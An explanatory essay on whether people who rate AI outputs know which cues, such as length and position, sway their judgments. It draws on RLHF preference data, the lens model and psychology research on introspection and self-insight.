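# Do human raters know which cues drive their judgments of AI outputs?

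## How raters judge AI outputs and how their self-knowledge is tested

Raters are people who compare, score or label what AI systems produce. They include paid annotators, ordinary users, and people who judge arguments between two AI systems. Developers train models on these judgments and use them to decide which model is better. They also ask raters for reasons, which are useful only to the extent that raters know what influenced their judgments. Psychologists were studying whether people know this about other kinds of judgment decades before chatbots existed.

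The rating task in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, is typical. A crowdworker first fills in a survey about what matters in an AI model generally. They then type an opening message, up to four language models answer it, and the crowdworker scores every answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, the crowdworker reports how well the top-rated answer did on seven attributes, including fluency, factuality and safety, and how much each attribute counted in choosing it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 such answers, scored by 1,396 people. The median answer was only 57 words long, yet the highest and lowest scores for answers to the same message typically differed by 52 points.

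The usual format in commercial work is simpler. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer, and its raw material is mostly comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. Developers then reduce the rater's mark to a binary signal: A beat B, or B beat A. That record is a preference label. From a large stock of labels they train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. In the usual formulation the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

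1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The reward model then scores new outputs in the raters' place. A label carries no reason with it. An answer that won on length and an answer that won on accuracy leave the same record, which is how a cue that no rater mentions can enter the training signal.

People also judge AI outputs in red-teaming and debate. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, and they or separate reviewers rate how harmful the result is. In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question that a human judge could not easily settle alone, and the judge picks a winner.

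### What a rater may know about a cue

A cue is a concrete feature of an output or its presentation that may sway a judgment, such as its length, a bulleted list, a confident tone or its position on the screen. Suppose a rater prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word one. She may not have noticed the difference in length, or she may have noticed it without knowing that it raised the score she gave. If she does know, she may approve of that influence because she wanted detail, or she may wish it had not affected her.

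In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the article behind much of this research, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) distinguished not noticing a stimulus from not knowing its effect. In their own experiments, they made sure participants knew the stimulus was there. Newell and Shanks (2014) give an example of each in their critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*. A diner may not notice where a dish appeared on the menu, and a doctor may see every relevant feature of a mammogram but be wrong about how she combines them into a diagnosis. Raters can see an output's length and lists, so any ignorance about them will mostly be about their effect, as with the doctor. An output's position on the screen may be more like the dish's place on the menu, which the diner didn't notice.

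Whether raters know that a cue influences them is separate from whether they endorse its influence. A rater may be unaware of an influence she would defend, or may know that flattery works on her and dislike it. Nisbett and Wilson assumed that people who knew about position effects would try to overcome them, which is a reasonable assumption for position. Length is less clear-cut, since Chen and colleagues found that some PRISM participants asked in writing for longer answers and others asked for shorter ones.

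Many researchers who study AI ratings only measure how some feature of the outputs relates to the scores. This can show that the feature influences raters, but not whether raters know it does, because the researchers don't ask them what influenced their ratings.

### The lens model

Most of these tests share a framework that Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that a judge has to infer something she cannot observe directly from cues that she can. The cues are fallible, and they usually correlate with one another. In an early application from 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' scores on a standard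 IQ test was 0.47.

A rater who reads an answer on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as those clinicians. She cannot see whether the answer is accurate, so she forms an impression of its accuracy from its names, figures, headings and lack of hedging. This impression is a perceived attribute, a quality the rater believes the output has.

One side of the lens describes how well the cues indicate real quality, and the other describes how heavily the judge relies on them. Self-knowledge concerns only this reliance. A rater who knows that she relies on length has good self-knowledge even if length is a poor guide to accuracy. Another rater may be excellent at spotting errors but have no idea how she does it.

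Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the model its usual mathematical form. For k cues, a rating is a weighted sum:

rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + error

Here x₁ is the value of the first cue in a given answer, and w₁ is its captured weight, meaning how much that cue counts in a statistical model fitted to the rater's judgments. Researchers estimate the weights by regression over many ratings, with the cues on a common scale so that the weights are comparable. The error term includes the rater's inconsistency and the effects of any cues the researcher didn't measure.

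The share of judgment left in the error term varies a good deal. Across the 78 papers in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, the linear model's predictions correlated 0.80 on average with the judges' responses. But when judges had to find the cues themselves instead of receiving a list, there were signs that they used information the investigators had left out. Raters of AI answers always work without a list. Chen and colleagues' fullest model included twelve text features, the identity of the language model and the answer's position, but it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt.

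To measure self-knowledge, researchers also need the rater's own account. A common method, which Newell and Shanks describe, is to have each person divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each one mattered. These are the stated weights. Self-insight is the correlation between the stated weights s and the captured weights w, where s̄ and w̄ are their means:

self-insight = Σ(sⱼ − s̄)(wⱼ − w̄) / √[Σ(sⱼ − s̄)² · Σ(wⱼ − w̄)²]

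An invented rater shows how the formula behaves. Both sets of weights add up to 100 over four items, so both means are 25.

| Item | Stated weight | Captured weight | Stated minus 25 | Captured minus 25 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarity | 30 | 15 | 5 | −10 | −50 |
| Tone | 15 | 10 | −10 | −15 | 150 |
| Length | 5 | 50 | −20 | 25 | −500 |

The products sum to −400. The squared deviations sum to 1,150 for the stated weights and 950 for the captured weights, and the square root of 1,150 × 950 is about 1,045. Self-insight is therefore about −0.38, and this rater appears to have her own priorities roughly backwards.

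If the questionnaire leaves out length, the remaining pairs are 50 and 25, 30 and 15, and 15 and 10, and their correlation is about 0.99, even though the rater's judgments are the same. She has the order and spacing of accuracy, clarity and tone almost exactly right, but she is badly wrong about length. How well she appears to know her own judgments therefore depends on whether the questionnaire asks about length. This omission is realistic, since the PRISM survey had no item on length.

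### Four tests of self-knowledge

The most direct test is to compare weights, as in the example, and see whether a person's account matches a statistical summary of their judgments. Researchers do this in two ways, which measure different things. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, correlated the two sets of weights within each person, across nine attributes, after 100 choices. A high correlation means that people know which attributes mattered more to them. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people choose repeatedly among hypothetical high schools and computed a correlation for each attribute across people. Here, a high correlation means that the people who say they care most about graduation rates also weight them most.

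A low correlation is harder to interpret. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, the correlations averaged 0.52. The researchers also simulated choosers who followed the participants' stated weights exactly, and these reached only 0.79 because of measurement noise. This makes 0.79 a fairer maximum than 1 for judging the participants' result.

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the regression used to test judges' self-knowledge can itself be wrong about which cues they use. He and his colleagues had built a statistical formula that used seven cues to predict university offers. When they analysed its output with the regression they had used on human judges, it identified only five cues as reliably used. By the usual standard, a person who judged exactly as the formula did and reported using all seven cues would be said to overstate how many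 they used.

Raters' stated weights are also an imperfect measure of their self-knowledge. Raters give these weights once, often after hundreds of judgments, and may take a question about importance to mean what ought to matter in the task. They may also recognise their own pattern of weights more easily than they can state it in numbers. Newell and Shanks report a study in which doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, the doctors looked at twelve bar charts of captured weights, one of them their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they had decided. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

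The rater's account and the researcher's measure may also describe different things. When a rater says that accuracy mattered, she means accuracy as she perceived it, but the researcher may have measured it by counting figures and capitalised names. Chen and colleagues treat this kind of mismatch as an alternative explanation for apparent lack of insight, and it applies to almost any study of text.

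Researchers get much firmer evidence of a cue's influence by manipulating it and then asking people about it. They randomly assign people to see a version with or without the cue, then compare the two groups' judgments. Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, with Tide as the target answer. Across eight such pairs, exposure doubled the frequency of the target words from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. When asked about the pairs directly, about a third said the words had probably had an effect.

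Even here, the conclusion about self-knowledge is less certain than the conclusion about influence. The experiment measures a cue's average effect on a group, so it cannot identify which individuals the cue swayed. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced, and the ratio ranged from 0 to 244% depending on the word. The students who reported an influence were not necessarily the ones affected. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that some participants in their studies may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

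Newell and Shanks add that the question has to concern the immediate cause of the decision. Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, and believe that because her mother once told her something. If she mentions health but not her mother, she has still explained her choice correctly. The same could be true of a rater who calls a long answer "more informative", if its length made it seem informative and that impression decided the score. Researchers who asked only about length would then record a failure of insight, even though the rater had correctly reported the immediate cause of the score.

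The observer control addresses the possibility that people can report accurately on their judgments without any inner knowledge of them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people read a job applicant's file, judged how intelligent she was, and reported how facts about her had affected the judgment. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects. Observers who had seen only one-line descriptions of the same facts scored 0.98. It is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence, so the readers could have answered without remembering how they had judged her. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed to count a report as evidence of awareness only when it is more accurate than an observer's.

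Morris and colleagues used a stricter comparison, in which each observer saw all the choices one particular person had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. If the person still describes her weights more accurately than the observer does, she has information beyond her visible choices and common knowledge. The most obvious source is introspection, but she might instead be relying on a private theory about herself, as a Manhattan resident might assume that she trades space for location. A tie is less conclusive because the two could have reached the same correct answer in different ways.

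Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) argue in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that ambiguities of this sort stalled the observer method in the 1980s. In their view, the field lacked explanations that were certainly wrong to compare with ordinary ones. They obtained such explanations by swapping the choice. A participant picks the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly hands over the other photograph, and the participant explains the choice. Often the participant does not notice the swap, a failure the researchers call choice blindness. The explanation is then a confabulation, a sincere account that misses the real cause, because the participant chose the other face.

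When Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with those for unswapped choices, they found very few differences in the language. A fluent, detailed reason is therefore poor evidence that the reason influenced the choice. But the swap does not show which cue drove the original choice. It also does not prove that people confabulate when nobody has tricked them, because true and invented reasons may sound alike.

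### When longer answers also say more

In nearly all data on AI ratings, cues occur together, and manipulation is the only one of the four tests that directly addresses this problem. For example, longer answers tend to get higher scores, but they may also contain more facts or address more of the question.

A hypothetical example shows how a correlation between cues can mislead researchers. Suppose raters care about how informative an answer is, with a weight of 0.6 on a standardised scale, and don't care about length, but length and informativeness correlate at 0.7. A researcher who measures only length will find a captured weight for it of 0 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A rater who says that length didn't affect her judgment will then appear to be wrong about herself, even though she is right.

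The same figures also fit the opposite explanation, that raters use length as a stand-in for information they have no time to check. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. We would expect this result whether the longer answers contained more or only seemed to. The researchers compared each rater's judgments of answers to the same prompt, which ruled out differences between prompts and between people. They could not rule out differences in content that their text measures missed, and they present their results as associations.

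An experimenter can better separate length from content by padding an answer without adding information, although padding also makes the answer more repetitive, and raters may react to that. Separating cues creates another problem when the aim is to test self-insight. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs because they usually occur together in real patients. If she is given hypothetical patients in whom the two are unrelated, she may still rely sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. The regression then gives each sign a moderate weight, while she calls both highly important. In one set of experiments they cite, the weights people stated agreed better with those captured by regression when the researchers kept the natural correlations between cues. Artificial pairs of AI answers that separate length from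 content could therefore make raters look less self-aware than they are in their ordinary work.

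## The stockings experiment and the dispute over introspection

Another way to separate a cue from quality is to offer people identical options. Nisbett and Wilson did this in the best-known experiment on self-knowledge. They had been trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of the garments on display, and noticed that position had an effect instead.

The researchers set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and told passers-by that they were running a consumer survey. They asked 52 people which pair was the best quality and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look that suggested they thought they had misheard the question or that the interviewer was mad.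 In a larger study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also heavily favoured the one on the right.

In another of these studies, people noticed an influence but mistook the effect for the cause. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly, and half saw him act as a rigid disciplinarian who distrusted his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their overall opinion of him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A rater could make the same mistake if an AI answer's friendly tone makes it seem more factual and she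 then says she likes it because it is factual.

People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. In one study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some received a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Average ratings of the extract's emotional impact differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

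Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the studies can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life. But Nisbett and Wilson were no better than their participants at predicting which stimuli would influence people's judgments. Most of the stimuli they expected to have an effect had none, and many they expected to have no effect were influential.

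### Plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people report how a stimulus influenced them, they judge how plausible it is that this kind of stimulus would cause this kind of response, rather than recalling the process itself. They base this judgment on causal beliefs that they already held or could have formed without the experience. Many of these beliefs come from their culture. A driver who says she stopped because the light changed is citing an explicit rule. A golfer who blames his bad mood on a bad round may have noticed the connection before. Without a rule or past experience to go on, people look for a cause that seems to resemble the effect.

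One of their examples is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties and checked that his worst enemies had stayed away. An observer could have reached the same answer without the check.

According to this theory, a report is right when the belief behind it fits the case, so a belief that is true in general can still produce a wrong report. Graphic detail often makes a story more upsetting, for example, but the description of the crib didn't. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the real influence comes easily to mind and seems a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible causes. They expected people to be especially unaware of what they called the mechanics of judgment, such as an item's position and its contrast with the item before it, which few people would think of as reasons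 to like a nightgown.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is attending to, what she feels and what she plans, usually better than an observer does. But they doubted that she could observe how one of these mental states had produced another.

### The job-applicant experiment

Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows (1977) tested the theory with the job-applicant experiment, whose result for intelligence appeared earlier. They wanted the same people to give both accurate and inaccurate reports. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether, according to the file, she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent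 and flexible the applicant was, and said how each factor had affected each judgment. Observers who had not read the file estimated the same effects.

Nisbett and Wilson give the correlations between the readers' reports, the true effects and the observers' estimates.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
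| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers' reports were accurate only for intelligence. For the other three judgments, their reports bore little relation to the true effects but still resembled the observers' estimates, as we would expect if both groups were answering from the same beliefs.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each rests on only five factors and a group average can make a reader seem mistaken when she has correctly described her own unusual reaction. In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and reported clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the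 processes that people supposedly could not report. They thought it more useful to ask under what conditions people have access than whether they have it at all.

Beauvois and Cambon (1997) explored one such condition in a later experiment, reported in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*. They gave 96 business students a similar file, varying the academic record, the coffee and the accident. They told half the students to form an overall impression, as a personnel director would, and the other half to memorise as many details as they could. All the students then made the four judgments and reported what had affected those judgments. Across the twelve combinations of fact and judgment, the correlation between reported and actual effects was 0.25 among students who had formed an impression and 0.97 among those who had memorised the details.

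Memorising does not seem to have improved the students' introspection, because the two groups gave similar reports, which correlated 0.85 with each other. Their judgments differed. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the students who formed an impression drew conclusions as they read and lost track of what had led to them. The others probably reached their judgments at the end, by applying common beliefs to the facts they remembered, so those beliefs also described their judgments correctly. A rater who reads an answer quickly and forms an opinion on the way seems closer to the students who formed an impression. If she worked through a checklist instead, her reports might become more accurate simply because she had started judging in the way she already believed she did.

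### Position or order of inspection

The most specific objection to the stockings study is that shoppers may not have been responding to position. Newell and Shanks, who credit the argument to Smith and Miller, point out that shoppers examined the pairs one at a time from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before. She takes the second pair over the first, the third over the second and the fourth over the third, and ends up with the rightmost. She was then judging quality, and she is correct to say so and to deny that position mattered to her. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a different apartment each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. Nobody would say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

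Taken literally, this rule predicts too much, because everyone who followed it would choose the rightmost pair. A looser version fits better. Imagine a shopper who compares her current favourite with the next pair and, since the two are identical, is equally likely to keep it or switch. After three comparisons, the chances that each pair is her final choice are:

- rightmost: 1/2
- third from the left: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
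- second from the left: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8
- leftmost: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

The rightmost pair is four times as likely to be chosen as the leftmost, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found, even though the shopper has no preference for the right. The ratio could therefore arise if position only set the order of comparison, though the calculation doesn't establish that people chose this way. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers might have been holding off on the garments they saw early. An experimenter could separate the effect of order from a preference for the right by having half the shoppers start from the right.

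Newell and Shanks argue that to show shoppers were unaware of what drove their choices, the interviewers would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, and found that they denied it. The interviewers asked only about position. This is a strong objection to the conclusion about introspection, but the shoppers' reasons would still have misled anyone who relied on them to learn about the stockings. The shoppers said that one pair was better when all four were the same, and many would presumably have praised a different pair if the researchers had reversed the order.

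The study is also unusual because the four pairs of stockings were identical, so shoppers could not give a correct reason, based on the stockings, for calling one pair the best. Raters face a similar problem when two AI answers are nearly identical, but not when one is right and the other is wrong. The swapped-photograph study by Johansson and colleagues avoids this problem because the faces differed and people had a real preference to explain.

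*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that the usual reading of the stockings case mistakes what introspection is for. On this view, people introspect on the process of deciding, not on its psychological causes. Shoppers could therefore know how they compared the stockings without knowing why they chose the pair they did. The paper also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back at a past decision. Even if this defence of introspection succeeds, it doesn't make the shoppers' explanations any more accurate. AI developers who ask raters for reasons usually get the same kind of explanation, because raters write their reasons after they have chosen.

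### When and how researchers ask

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of a report depends largely on when the question is asked and how it is worded. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. People who think aloud during a task voice these thoughts as they occur. If they are asked later, they will have forgotten some of them, and if they are asked about something they never attended to, they can only infer an answer. The evidence for reports made during a task includes a card-sorting experiment in which people said on each trial where they were going to put the card, and did so on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

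Few of the questions that Nisbett and Wilson discuss meet these conditions. In an earlier experiment by Nisbett, an interviewer told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they thought that was. Ericsson and Simon note that it isn't clear that the interviewer was asking for a memory. They add that many of the studies measured an effect by comparing separate groups. A student who saw only the cold version of the teacher cannot remember how she would have responded to the warm one.

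The two sides agree more than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know such things as their sensations, plans and focus of attention, which Ericsson and Simon placed in short-term memory. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that their studies could not show that people would never be accurate. They allowed that a researcher might get better reports by interrupting people mid-judgment or coaching them to watch their own thoughts, but considered such procedures remote from real life.

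People who are thinking aloud don't mention cues that affect them without drawing their attention, and length may be such a cue. Ericsson and Simon also accept that practice can make steps of a task automatic, so that people stop reporting them. They cite the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a think-aloud record is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. A rater who says "this one names its sources" while comparing two answers has very probably noticed the sources. But if she never mentions length, it may still have affected her, especially if she has already compared several hundred pairs.

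Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, raised a different problem with the questions. They argued that demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what the researcher expects, undermined the results. A likely example is a study in which some students watched a documentary film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions and asked them to mark any rating that the noise had affected. The noise had no detectable effect, but 55% said that it had lowered at least one rating. Some of them may just have been agreeing with the experimenter, a possibility that Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Agreement cannot explain the stockings result, because the interviewers suggested an influence and people denied it. Embarrassment might explain some of those denials, but not why nobody mentioned position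 unprompted.

Newell and Shanks turned such complaints into general standards. A test of awareness should ask about the immediate cause of a judgment, and should do so during the judgment or very soon afterwards. It should give people the same prompts to memory that they had when they judged, and their answers should not depend on a wish to please the researcher. They describe an experiment by David Lagnado and colleagues that came closer to meeting these standards. People learned to predict an outcome from several cues, and on every trial they rated how much they had relied on each cue. Their ratings correlated strongly with the weights that the researchers estimated from their predictions. In another experiment in the same series, giving the ratings did not change how well people did the task.

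Newell and Shanks also cite studies from the 1980s in which people's reports about themselves were more accurate than observers' predictions. Later research on how people choose homes and films also found accurate reports. Together, these results count against the strongest version of the 1977 position, that people never know more about their own judgments than an observer does. They don't show that people know about every influence. Lagnado's participants rated their reliance on cues the experimenter had listed, so they didn't have to discover an influence they hadn't suspected.

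Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed with Newell and Shanks that poor measures of awareness weaken the evidence for unconscious influence, but thought the two had understated how much evidence remained. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a reply to the commentaries on their review, Shanks and Newell held to their main conclusion but conceded that people may put together the knowledge they report only after they have decided. Even when a researcher asks people at the moment of decision, it is difficult to establish that the knowledge they report affected their choice.

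### Predictions for raters of AI outputs

Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people who rate AI outputs will be right about influential cues that everyone considers relevant. If a rater marks an answer down for an obvious arithmetic error, she will probably name the error, because it is easy to recall and a plausible reason for a low score. The theory also predicts that raters will be wrong about cues that nobody suspects. If a rater favours whichever answer she reads second, or scores a mediocre answer highly because the one before it was terrible, she will probably give a reason based on the content.

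Nisbett and Wilson's account also predicts that a rater will sometimes cite features that did not influence her. An answer with a list of references may score no higher than the same answer without one, yet the rater may say that the references impressed her, much as the students said Updike's description of the crib had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook the effect of things that did not happen, so a rater who dislikes an answer because it never acknowledges her distress may instead find fault with something the answer does contain.

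Researchers had found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could describe with at least some accuracy how much weight they gave each cue, and Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to their training. Rating guidelines could have the same effect. A rater told to put accuracy first can list accuracy as her main reason without recalling any of her judgments. Nisbett and Wilson suggested controlling for this by asking people for their weights before they see any cases. Only the improvement over those first answers would count as evidence of awareness.

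Length is hard to classify. Some raters think a good answer is thorough, and those who have read about chatbots padding their answers may suspect that length sways them. Under the theory, both groups would be more likely to report an effect of length, but no better at telling which of their ratings it had changed.

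## Choices between homes and films, where people reported their weights well

Psychologists were comparing stated weights with captured weights well before Nisbett and Wilson. They call the method policy capturing because it treats the captured weights as the judge's policy. In *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed a field that already had several hundred studies. They concluded that judges overstate how much they rely on minor cues. If the stated weights have to add up to 100, they must also understate how much they rely on major ones.

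An experiment with two stockbrokers shows why that conclusion is hard to assess. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked one broker for the fewest factors he could comfortably base a recommendation on. He chose 11, including dividend yield and the trend in trading volume, and gave an elaborate rationale for each. Slovic reduced each factor to two values, such as high or low, and used combinations of these values to describe 128 invented companies. Over three weeks, both brokers rated how strongly they would recommend each stock.

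Only six of the 11 factors had a statistically significant effect of their own on the first broker's ratings. But when he divided 100 points among the factors afterwards, his stated weights were extremely close to one set of weights estimated from his ratings. His colleague's stated weights were less accurate.

Slovic also calculated a second set of captured weights, and neither broker's stated weights matched it. The first set measured how far the average rating moved when a factor changed. The second measured the share of variance the factor explained, which depends on the square of that movement. Suppose changing each of four factors in turn moves the average rating by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 points. Scaled to total 100, these movements give weights of 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5, but their squares give about 73, 18, 4.5 and 4.5. A broker who states the first four weights describes the movements exactly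 but overstates both minor factors almost threefold by the second measure.

Slovic preferred the first measure partly because it agreed better with what the brokers said, and he assumed that experts should have some insight into their own weighting. The agreement is therefore hardly independent evidence that the brokers had such insight, though this may still be a sensible way to choose a measure.

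The first broker may still have been right to list the five factors that showed no significant effect. A study may be too small to detect a modest effect, and *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment* criticises researchers for ignoring this possibility. Factors can also matter in combination. The broker treated rising trading volume as a good sign when the price trend was up and as a bad sign when it was down, and effects like these partly cancel out in an average. Similarly, a rater who likes long answers to hard questions but dislikes them for easy ones might show almost no average effect of length, even if length affected every score she gave.

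Recognition tests give a more favourable picture of self-knowledge. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could often pick out their own policy from a set that included other people's. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family physicians tried to identify bar charts of their captured weights. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves, so some of their mistakes may have come from forgetting, or from the similarity of the charts, rather than from not knowing how they had judged.

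### One hundred choices

Morris and colleagues thought the older studies were also wrong to assume that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, when many people take shortcuts. If someone chooses by price alone, a model built on that assumption may misdescribe how she chooses, and her own account will then seem wrong. Most of the older studies had also used small groups of students.

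Morris and colleagues recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies and kept between 235 and 251 after excluding those who failed attention and comprehension checks. In two studies people chose between hypothetical homes to rent, and in the third between real films. A table described each option by nine named attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for films. The film values came from a database of user ratings. People made ten practice choices and then 100 real ones, and had to wait seven seconds before each. In the film study, they later had to watch the trailer for a film they had chosen, which gave them a reason to choose sincerely.

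The instructions told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to report on it. After the last choice, participants first described in their own words how they had chosen, though the published analysis leaves these descriptions out. They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the attributes they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each one fitted what they had done:

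- choosing on a single attribute and ignoring the rest
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts
- noticing which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

A person using the third shortcut considers only that a home of 2,000 square feet is larger than one of 1,600. Without the shortcut, they also consider how much larger it is. If homes in the study range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, the two homes score 0.5 and 0.3 for size.

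The shortcuts combine into six possible methods, one of which is to use none of them. Under every method, option A has a value V(A), the weighted sum of its attributes, and the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−β(V(A) − V(B)))

where β describes how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. The equation has the same form as the one for reward models, but here the researchers fitted it to one person at a time. They fitted all six methods to each person's choices, with a penalty for methods flexible enough to fit almost anything. They then averaged the captured weights across the methods, counting the more probable methods more heavily.

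The researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods were known. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts in more than 80% of cases. Only 40% of the real participants used the full weighted sum that earlier researchers had assumed everyone used.

The table gives the main results. The correlations are averages across participants.

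| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Correlation, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correlation, each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Share who named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row leaves out people who relied on a single attribute, about half of those choosing homes and 15% of those choosing films. Someone who chose on size alone and says so easily scores a perfect 1, so including these people could raise the correlations. Without them, the correlations are only slightly lower. The third row addresses the possibility that people know which attributes they ignored but have little idea how they ranked the rest. The correlations fall again, most clearly for films, but remain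 well above zero.

People knew less about their method than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% of participants named their whole method correctly, much better than the one in six expected from guessing, but most got some part wrong.

Participants' accuracy also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave them questionnaires about how introspective they were, along with tests of attention and reasoning, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. An AI developer therefore probably couldn't find raters with good self-knowledge by asking applicants how introspective they are.

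### What observers and experts expected

Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that observers will judge the weights behind a person's choices as accurately as the person does. Morris and colleagues tested this with paid observers, 212 for homes and 209 for films, who had to click each option the participant had picked. The participants themselves received no bonus for accuracy.

The participants still did better than the observers, whose average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films, at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. For homes, an attentive stranger could therefore work out much of what people reported about themselves. Correlations were lower overall in the film study, but it gave better evidence of private knowledge. The participants' stated weights explained five times as much of the variation in captured weights as the observers' reports did, compared with twice as much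 for homes.

The participants' advantage might still have come from private theories about themselves. If so, we might expect observers of a similar age and background to do better than other observers, and participants with more experience of renting homes or choosing films to be more accurate about themselves, but neither was the case. Morris and colleagues consider introspection the most plausible explanation but accept that they haven't ruled out the alternatives.

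Most specialists expected the reports to be less accurate than they were. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, including the instruction to pay attention, and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior faculty had the lowest average, at 0.32. However, the experts predicted that 36% of participants would name their whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

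*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), a different study of home buying, examined whether stated weights predict later choices. In the study, 239 people chose among three hypothetical homes 14 times, using six attributes, and stated their weights. They repeated the task with new homes a day or two later. The correlation between stated and captured weights averaged 0.54 in the first session. This isn't comparable with the 0.80 above, because Cash and Oppenheimer calculated it across people for each attribute.

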